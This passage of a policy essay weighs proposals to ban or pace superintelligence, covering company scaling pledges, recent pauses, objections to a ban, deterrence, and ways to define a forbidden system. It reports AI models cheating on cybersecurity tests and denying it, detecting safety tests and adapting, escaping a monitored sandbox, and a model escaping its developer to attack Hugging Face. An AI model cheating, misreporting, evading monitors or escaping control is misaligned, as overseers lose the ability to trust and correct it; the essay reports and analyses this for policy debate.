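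The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, but they don't ask anyone to slow down now. The statement leaves open what would trigger a slowdown, how much development should slow, and who would decide. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

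The signatories disagree about what they want. In a comment collected in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist at the company Thinking Machines, would like the laboratories to design the system themselves before the government steps in.

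The statement is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but not that they would accept a particular limit, because a company can support research into ways to slow or stop AI development without agreeing when to use them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows what can happen to a firm promise as the threshold that triggers it gets closer. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities outran its safeguards. It modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to a British government initiative, called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

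A footnote in the first version also said that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

The early departures from the policy were small. Anthropic (2026) lists several from the first year, including a set of tests that finished three days late and others that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that none posed more than minimal risk.

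Anthropic then began to loosen some requirements. In March 2025 it dropped a 2023 promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. In May 2025, the same month it put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect, it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model, from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand.

The ASL-3 safeguards are the best evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. They include programs that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic (2026) reports that it improved these programs to comply with the policy. But Anthropic could introduce the safeguards at reasonable cost, so doing so did not test whether it would pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

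The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, before it reached the levels where compliance would be hardest. It gave three reasons. Tests had become ambiguous, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had moved slowly and were putting competitiveness first. And some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. For example, researchers at RAND had found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

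The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says that Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone. In the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
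- **Every competitor is careful.** If all the companies with such models can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise applies in a close race where at least one rival is careless, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to.

Anthropic has also reversed its position in the 2023 footnote and can now argue that a model adds little to the danger others have already created. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report containing it.

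The threshold for automated research has been hard to define as well. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross it this way if overall progress stayed steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. A regulator more worried about companies depending on AI for research might define the threshold differently.

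According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. One participant in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. But the policy was always open to revision, and Anthropic published both the change and its reasons. The new version also added regular risk reports, some of them with outside review. Anthropic may therefore have kept to the letter of its policy, but it dropped the promise to pause, which others may have relied on, before that promise had been tested.

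### Promises that depend on rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

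These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, since OpenAI could not use it in secret. But OpenAI itself would judge the effect on risk, and being more careful than a reckless competitor is a low standard. The clause also covers Critical systems, so OpenAI could respond to a reckless rival by requiring weaker safeguards even at the level where the framework now calls for a halt.

Both companies have a reasonable argument for such exceptions, because a careful developer that stops alone may leave AI development to careless ones. But the exceptions mean that each company's restraint depends partly on what the others do, and no outside body makes them all stop at the same point.

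Google's record shows that companies can drop unconditional promises too. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025, when two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. The promise had no threshold and no exception for rivals, but Google could still withdraw it at any time. It restricted the purpose of Google's work, so it never required the company to leave a general-purpose model unbuilt.

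### What companies have held back

OpenAI's actions in summer 2026 are the strongest evidence that a company will sometimes stop. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the July incident. It also restricted tests of models that could run code or reach outside tools, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

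OpenAI also applied the framework to Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the July attack. The company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, and it treated this uncertainty as a reason for caution, as a good if-then commitment requires. However, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused only "some portions" of its work on Astra and said from the start that it would eventually release the model. The framework calls for a halt to further development, which sounds broader.

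OpenAI released Astra in early September, less than a month after that report, so it had built the system and briefly delayed it. The framework allows development to resume once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so the release was not necessarily a breach. But OpenAI itself had set the threshold, judged the model and written the conditions for going ahead.

OpenAI also built the model behind most of the July attack, and said in its disclosure, which Nolan quotes, that it had since deactivated and encrypted it. The company came closest to leaving a system unbuilt when it kept the large reinforcement learning run on hold, but even that was a postponement. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* quotes the company as saying that it was doing smaller training runs in the meantime. Axios reports that by 8 September, despite the pause, OpenAI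 had an unreleased model more powerful than Astra, the model that had caused the concern.

Anthropic did not join the pause. It said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Anthropic had already held back a model for a different reason. In April 2026 it decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. This was a real commercial sacrifice, and it gave defenders time to prepare. But people were still using the model, and in June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the general public. Anthropic had limited who could use a dangerous capability while it continued to develop more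 capable models.

The US government then imposed a stricter limit. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures show that a government can make companies withhold finished models at short notice, but they did not stop either company from training new ones. Nolan describes the process as having few rules and little transparency.

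OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses their models had found, and were adding safeguards to stop the models from helping people develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their research in this area, but the statement did not announce a pause. The restrictions limit who can learn about the weaknesses, but the systems that found them already exist, and a rival with similar models may find the same ones.

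Companies have delayed releases, restricted access and postponed training, but none of these cases shows a company abandoning a model because of what it might be able to do. This does not prove that if-then commitments fail, because they are meant to let development resume once safeguards are ready, and a delay may be all that a particular danger requires. But the evidence suggests that companies will accept short delays more readily than an indefinite halt, which their frameworks would require if adequate safeguards proved impossible.

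### Moving the decision outside the company

Some of these promises now have legal backing, but mainly those about release. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law and the European code of practice. The document commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high until further safeguards bring that risk down. The instruction to halt development at the Critical level comes from the separate, voluntary framework.

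Anthropic itself says in its current policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety, and whether each case is good enough. That would remove the main weakness of company frameworks, because a business under pressure to release a model would no longer judge its own evidence. It would also extend the limit to careless rivals, at least within the same country.

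The lead sponsors of what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI in the United States want companies to start without waiting for such a body. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, they asked all frontier laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development, slowing it until progress on safety has clearly overtaken progress on capabilities. State laws of this kind do not limit how capable a model may be, so for now the legislators cannot require companies to slow down.

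## The case against a ban

Opponents of a ban disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some think superintelligence is too far off to make laws about. Others expect it soon, and think a ban would leave the wrong people in control of it or make its arrival more dangerous. Several of their objections also apply to conditional limits.

### A ban would come too soon

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks, compares a ban on superintelligence with a ban on jet engines in 1920, before anyone had built one. In a 2024 post on X, he used a similar comparison to explain how technology becomes safe. He argued that nobody could have made long-distance passenger jets safe before the turbojet was invented, and that engineers did so afterwards through decades of testing and small improvements.

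LeCun also thinks that today's language models are the wrong starting point for superintelligence, because predicting text teaches a model too little about how the physical world works. He left Meta to start a company pursuing a different design. If he is right, lawmakers who act now are guessing which systems to forbid. The draft treaty's limits on training would stop companies from making better language models, even though those models might never become superintelligent.

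The history of jets also supports the case against a ban. The first jet airliner, the British Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952, and two Comets broke up in the air in 1954. Investigators recovered wreckage and traced the failures to metal fatigue, and manufacturers changed their designs. Supporters of a ban doubt that a superintelligence would leave anyone able to investigate a failure and correct it.

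LeCun's comparison also fits superintelligence better than dangerous capabilities. In summer 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, so a rule about such models would apply to systems that companies have already built. His objection therefore applies mainly to an outright ban. A conditional limit has much smaller downsides if the danger never appears.

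### Defending against AI where people use it

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against a ban in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but to change society over decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people then reorganise their work around those products. The last step is slow. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Organisations adopt AI even more slowly for tasks where mistakes are dangerous, which leaves time to find and correct faults.

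Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences placed where people use AI or where attackers would strike. They give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. A model can't distinguish a criminal's request for a persuasive email from a salesman's, so its developer can't reliably prevent the misuse. Email filters and browser warnings can stop the attack whoever wrote the message. Similarly, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether or not the customer had help from AI.

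They also think that restricting powerful models to a few companies would leave society more fragile. Everyone else would get less practice at defending against such models, so a single theft or leak could do great damage. Better defences would be useful whether AI advanced quickly or slowly.

The July incident provides evidence for both sides. The damage to Hugging Face was limited, but the attack came from a model that OpenAI had not released. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect them from a system that breaks in.

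Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence soon. In late 2025 they published a joint statement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over much of AI research within a few years. Both groups agreed that if AI able to match people at nearly everything arrived soon, it would not be a normal technology. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, and that governments should watch for a company secretly using AI to rapidly improve AI. They still disagree about how soon such AI is likely.

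The argument for putting defences where AI is used counts against any rule that halts development, including a conditional one. It is compatible with audits and compulsory reporting, which Narayanan and Kapoor support.

### Losing the lead and accepting foreign control

The Trump administration argues that a country that restrains itself will lose its lead. It also rejects international control of AI, whatever other countries do.

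President Trump made the second objection at the United Nations on 22 September 2026, saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026) reports that he compared warnings about AI with predictions about global warming. Trump also refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" and said the Department of Justice would watch the technology, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

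His officials have taken the same position. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September that there was no case for a pause or for new global governance structures. He said countries should instead develop their own ability to understand and use AI.

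A serious democratic argument against a ban is that American voters could not remove an international council that regulated badly, as they can their own government. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, China could veto that council's decisions, including those about what American companies may build.

A few days after his speech, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot" and should not open its work to a rival, as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports. On 29 September he added that governing AI jointly with Xi Jinping would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* also quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who rejected a moratorium, arguing that "we'll lose the race to China".

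Trump's and Johnson's claims don't fit together well, because a country with a large lead can slow down for a while and still be ahead. If the lead is only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the United States could lose it by pausing alone, even briefly. The objection is therefore strong against a ban that one country adopts alone, and against a conditional limit that halts only that country's companies. It is much weaker against an agreement that stops both countries and lets each verify the other's compliance.

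This argument also assumes that China is racing for the same thing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* disputes this. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries and does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks. The Chinese government has also not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

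This is good evidence about China's priorities so far, but limited evidence about what it would do if the United States stopped. The latest five-year plan mentions exploring ways to develop general AI, and the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build it. Transformer also points out that American companies have used the supposed race to argue for government contracts and against regulation. That is a reason to examine their claims carefully, though the claims may still be true.

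Supporters of international control reply that the danger crosses borders. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, told the Security Council that no country could on its own contain an AI system outside human control (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued that even Cold War rivals had recognised the need to manage a shared threat to their existence (정, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, 2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) notes that China has been more open than the United States to UN oversight, but neither country supported the call by Finland's President and other leaders for binding safety measures.

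The administration supports some oversight of AI. An executive order from June asks developers to voluntarily submit certain frontier models for government review up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them, according to KSL. In October Trump announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But a voluntary review cannot stop a company that refuses it, and the Department of Justice would usually act after someone had been harmed, which would be too late for the kind of accident that supporters of a ban fear most.

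The administration has also become more willing to talk to China. In September, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), but neither agreement limits what anyone may build.

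The objection to international control applies to both conditional limits and an outright ban if an international body sets or enforces them. It does not apply to purely national rules, such as the part of the Sanders-Casar bill that binds American developers, which could take effect without the involvement of any foreign body.

### The cure could be worse

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that keeping powerful AI from spreading becomes harder as training becomes cheaper. Enforcement would then have to reach more people. The draft treaty would already monitor chip owners and researchers. Governments could misuse these monitoring powers against critics or commercial rivals.

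A ban could also preserve the present distribution of power between countries. According to 정, President Emmanuel Macron of France told the UN that nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers, and proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an open-source frontier model. The draft treaty would forbid this project and give the United States and China the first two seats on its council.

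American events in 2026 give some support to these fears. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, Trump wrote that his administration had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and singled out Amodei by name (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Government intervention also left users worldwide without two leading American models for 18 days in June (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). A licensing agency would give officials still more ways to reward allies and punish critics.

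However, the government did all this without a ban. Superintelligence could also concentrate power far more than inspectors would. A treaty could reduce the danger by giving more countries a vote and letting courts review decisions, but a larger council would find it harder to act quickly.

**Lost benefits.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped to make the risk widely known, gives the most striking argument about what a ban would cost. In his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and most diseases, so that everyone had the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they might live for about 1,400 years. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone.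 Building it increases average life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *p* is below about 97%.

This calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so it counts mainly against a permanent ban. A temporary ban requires a different calculation. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a one-year delay that reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points would save more lives than it lost. For example, reducing the risk from 10% to 9% would be enough.

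Bostrom's fuller models allow for progress on safety. Under many assumptions, the best course in these models is to move quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pause briefly before full deployment. He deliberately considers only people already alive in this paper. Someone who also cares about future generations has much more reason to wait, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing.

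A ban on superintelligence would leave many medical uses of AI legal. The draft treaty protects research on specialised systems, and Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that people can build controllable tools to cure diseases and advance science. Nobody knows how much those tools can do without more general abilities, so it is unclear how much a ban would sacrifice, though conditional limits would sacrifice less.

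AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in a 2023 essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, that a pause could make later progress dangerously fast. Chips and training methods would keep improving during the pause, and developers could use all the improvements at once when it ended. Society would then have less time to adapt at each stage. Researchers would also learn less about alignment in the meantime, because they would have no stronger models to study.

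If training methods kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, threefold a year, then after a five-year ban developers would need about 240 times less computing power to train an equally capable system (3^5 = 243), even without better chips. Progress might slow during the ban, but a much smaller gain in efficiency could still be dangerous.

A ban can avoid much of this jump if it also restricts research and chip production, as the draft treaty would, and if governments lift the limits gradually. But those measures require more monitoring and restrict more harmless work. A lighter ban would interfere less with ordinary life but lead to a larger jump when it was lifted. Conditional limits have the same problem if they halt many developers for years, but a short halt to a single model does not.

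### Deterrence instead of a treaty

Some people who take superintelligence seriously would rely on threats between states instead of a ban. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works in four steps:

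1. One state tries to build superintelligence before its rivals. If it succeeds, it may be able to overpower them. If it loses control of the system, they are in danger anyway.
2. The rivals face a disaster in both cases, so they have a strong reason to stop the project before it is finished.
3. They have the means to do so. Spies could tamper with a training run, hackers could damage its software or power supply, and armed forces could bomb the data centre as a last resort.
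4. The first state expects this response and does not make the attempt.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the main powers are already in roughly this position. To make it more stable, they want states to spell out which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to avoid mistakes. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and states could not check whether others were complying.

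A simple inequality shows what deterrence requires. Let *p* be the chance that a project will soon produce superintelligence, *s* the chance that sabotage would stop it, *L* the rival's loss if the project went ahead and succeeded, and *C* the cost of an attack, including retaliation. The rival has reason to attack if

*s* × *p* × *L* > *C*.

Deterrence works only if the rival can estimate these quantities and the builder expects it to act on them.

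Critics have concentrated on *p*. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that MAIM has an "observability problem". Satellites can detect a data centre but not a better training method that lets a developer do more with fewer chips. A state that misses the signs would act too late, while one that misreads them might attack a harmless project and start a war. David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft treaty, argued that MAIM needs a clearer threshold, because what counts as a "bid for dominance" is a matter of interpretation. If states wait until AI is visibly improving itself, they may have too little time to respond, so the threshold has to be something observable that happens earlier.

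Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not need perfect information, since nuclear powers have also lived with uncertainty about each other's intentions and limits. This is a fair point about the builder, who may hold back even if an attack is only possible. It is less convincing about the rival, because under MAIM a state has to strike first, based on an estimate, while a nuclear power can wait until an attack has begun and still retaliate.

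The July incident shows how difficult that estimate could be. OpenAI took more than a week to connect its own models to the attack on Hugging Face. A foreign intelligence service would have to understand a hidden project sooner and with less information.

MAIM is an alternative to a treaty, but it still needs a shared limit that states can recognise and a way to tell when a rival has crossed it. If states agreed on that limit and admitted inspectors to reduce the risk of mistakes, they would have much of what a treaty provides, enforced by the threat of sabotage.

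## Can the forbidden system be defined?

A treaty, a law, a company's promise and a threat of sabotage all need a line that a developer can recognise before crossing it. Drafters have tried five ways to draw one: counting the operations used in training, measuring what a model can do, watching how it behaves, setting a threshold of harm, and asking what the developer intended. A ban on development has to work before the dangerous system exists, so it matters how early each method can identify a forbidden system.

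| Line drawn by | Example | Earliest point at which anyone can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | Before training, from the developer's plans |
| Capability | Can help someone design a biological weapon | During training, once there is a model to test |
| Behaviour | Copies itself without permission | When testers or users see it happen |
| Harm | Could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident | Before training, but only as a forecast |
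| Purpose | Meant for use as a weapon | At any time, if someone can show what the developer intended |

### Training compute

The clearest way to define a forbidden system is by the number of operations used to train it. A developer can calculate that number in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run, and an inspector can check the same figures later. The US Senate bill S. 2938 defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the summary site CongressDocket. Anyone who deployed such a system without meeting the bill's requirements would pay at least $1 million a day, according to the copy of the text on Congress.wiki.

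But the number of operations doesn't show what a model has learned. A weather model trained with 10^26 operations would count as advanced, while many capable language models would not. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill covers systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, so it would not cover either model. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 would have forbidden both. Models trained on genetic sequences may be dangerous with even fewer operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 for them.

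A fixed threshold also gets weaker every year, because better designs, training methods and data let researchers train a more capable model with the same computing power. They can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on some of the large model's abilities using little computing power. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months is close to the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues use.

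Suppose a law passed today forbids training above 10^26 operations because that is what it takes to reach some dangerous ability. If the requirement falls threefold each year, then after *t* years a developer needs

10^26 ÷ 3^*t* operations.

After three years, producing the dangerous ability would take 10^26 ÷ 27 operations, or about 3.7 × 10^24. A training run slightly smaller than DeepSeek-R1's would be enough, and it would be legal. The figure is about 1.7 × 10^25 at the slow end of Ho's range and about 7 × 10^23 at the fast end.

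Progress may now be faster than these estimates assume. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, assessed the pace in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate, as reported by the blogger Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That covers progress from every source, including more chips, so it doesn't directly measure gains in training efficiency. If training methods alone improved at twice the old rate, the computing requirement would fall ninefold each year, from 10^26 operations to about 1.4 × 10^23 in three years. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest group that the draft treaty would leave unregistered, could complete that run in about fourteen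 weeks.

Further training after the original run makes the count of training operations even less informative. DeepSeek made R1 by further training its earlier model V3, which raised the total from about 3 × 10^24 operations to 4 × 10^24. DeepSeek reported that the score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 39% to 80%. A model can also reason for longer each time someone uses it, which improves its answers without adding to the training total.

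The threshold could be lowered repeatedly, but lawmakers have mostly kept that decision for themselves. Amendments made while California's SB 53 was in the legislature removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers it covers, and substituted a yearly report recommending changes to the legislature, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. Requiring a vote on each change is poorly suited to a threshold that needs to fall by two-thirds each year, particularly as each reduction would outlaw some research that was legal the year before.

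### Measured capability

A definition based on what a system can do tracks the danger more closely. The Sanders-Casar bill lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Uplift means how much more a person can do with the model than without it. A model that can explain how a virus infects cells gives some uplift to both vaccine researchers and terrorists, so a strict limit would forbid useful assistants for biologists. A looser limit, such as one on "substantial" uplift, leaves a court to decide what counts as substantial. The comparison also changes over time. Once people can download a model that gives dangerous help, a more capable model might pass the test because it adds little to what they already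 have.

Tests can miss a model's abilities. If a model designs a working attack, testers know it has that ability, but a failure is inconclusive. They may have prompted it badly, or given it too little time or the wrong tools, and someone else may succeed with the same model a month later.

Good tests are also becoming harder to build. METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the longest would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in a year. To calibrate a test of that length, METR would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each task, and new models might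 be too capable for the test by the time it was ready.

Work without a checkable answer is harder to score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model could therefore be far above or below "human level" depending on which tasks the law counts.

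Even close access to a company may not show whether it has crossed a line. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI that doubles the rate of progress. METR's range for the increase, 1.3 to 3 times, includes that threshold, and AI probably caused only part of the increase, so a regulator with these figures could not say whether Anthropic had crossed the line.

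Testers often read a model's written reasoning to see how it reached an answer and whether it was holding back, but this evidence is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as their intelligence increases. They rely on two indirect measures that they call imperfect, but OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate this problem.

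Capability tests are still useful because they are good at showing that a model has an ability, which is enough to trigger a halt. But under a ban, a developer would have to prove that its model lacks an ability, and the tests are much worse at showing that.

### Observed behaviour

One of the IDAIS red lines is that no AI system should "unduly increase its power and influence". A rule about behaviour like this one does not depend on how the model was made, so better training methods do not weaken it.

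Applied strictly, though, a rule about behaviour would cover every leading model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. Cheating in a test is much less serious than seizing power, and the rule could exempt minor cases. Someone would then have to decide how serious a deception must be, because the word "unduly" does not set a threshold.

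A definition based on behaviour also misses dangerous behaviour that nobody observes. OpenAI has reported that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that detects a test may behave better than in ordinary use. A developer who penalises bad behaviour in training may also teach the model to hide it.

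To measure how often models could avoid detection, AISI researchers told them to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These results overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the researchers had asked for the escape and were testing a version without its safeguards. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all its trials. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about one in six trials in the weakest one. ifeng adds that the monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

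The definition of self-copying or escape will mean the same in ten years, but evidence of either may be harder to get. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties monitors rely on are weakening. In the paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

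### Size of possible harm

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Both laws use the definition to decide what companies must assess and report, and neither forbids a model that poses such a risk.

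The figures are partly arbitrary. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the line at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to another California Assembly analysis. The list of forms does more to keep the definition narrow, because ordinary software can also cause damage on this scale. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers and cost large American companies more than $5 billion, by one estimate. Without the list, a ban based on the dollar figure could cover any model that helps run airlines or banks.

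With the list, the definition leaves out harm that builds up slowly. A million small frauds could cost more than $1 billion without any single incident approaching that amount. The July attack on Hugging Face also fell far below both figures, although it was the clearest warning so far that a model can escape its developer's control.

Harm thresholds go out of date more slowly than the others, since 50 deaths will matter as much in 2040 as they do now. Inflation lowers the real value of $1 billion, but a legislature can easily correct that. However, nobody can measure harm before it happens. The laws quantify the size of the harm but not its probability, and "foreseeable and material" could mean a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand. Two honest experts could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether such a law forbids it.

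### Purpose and the general-purpose criterion

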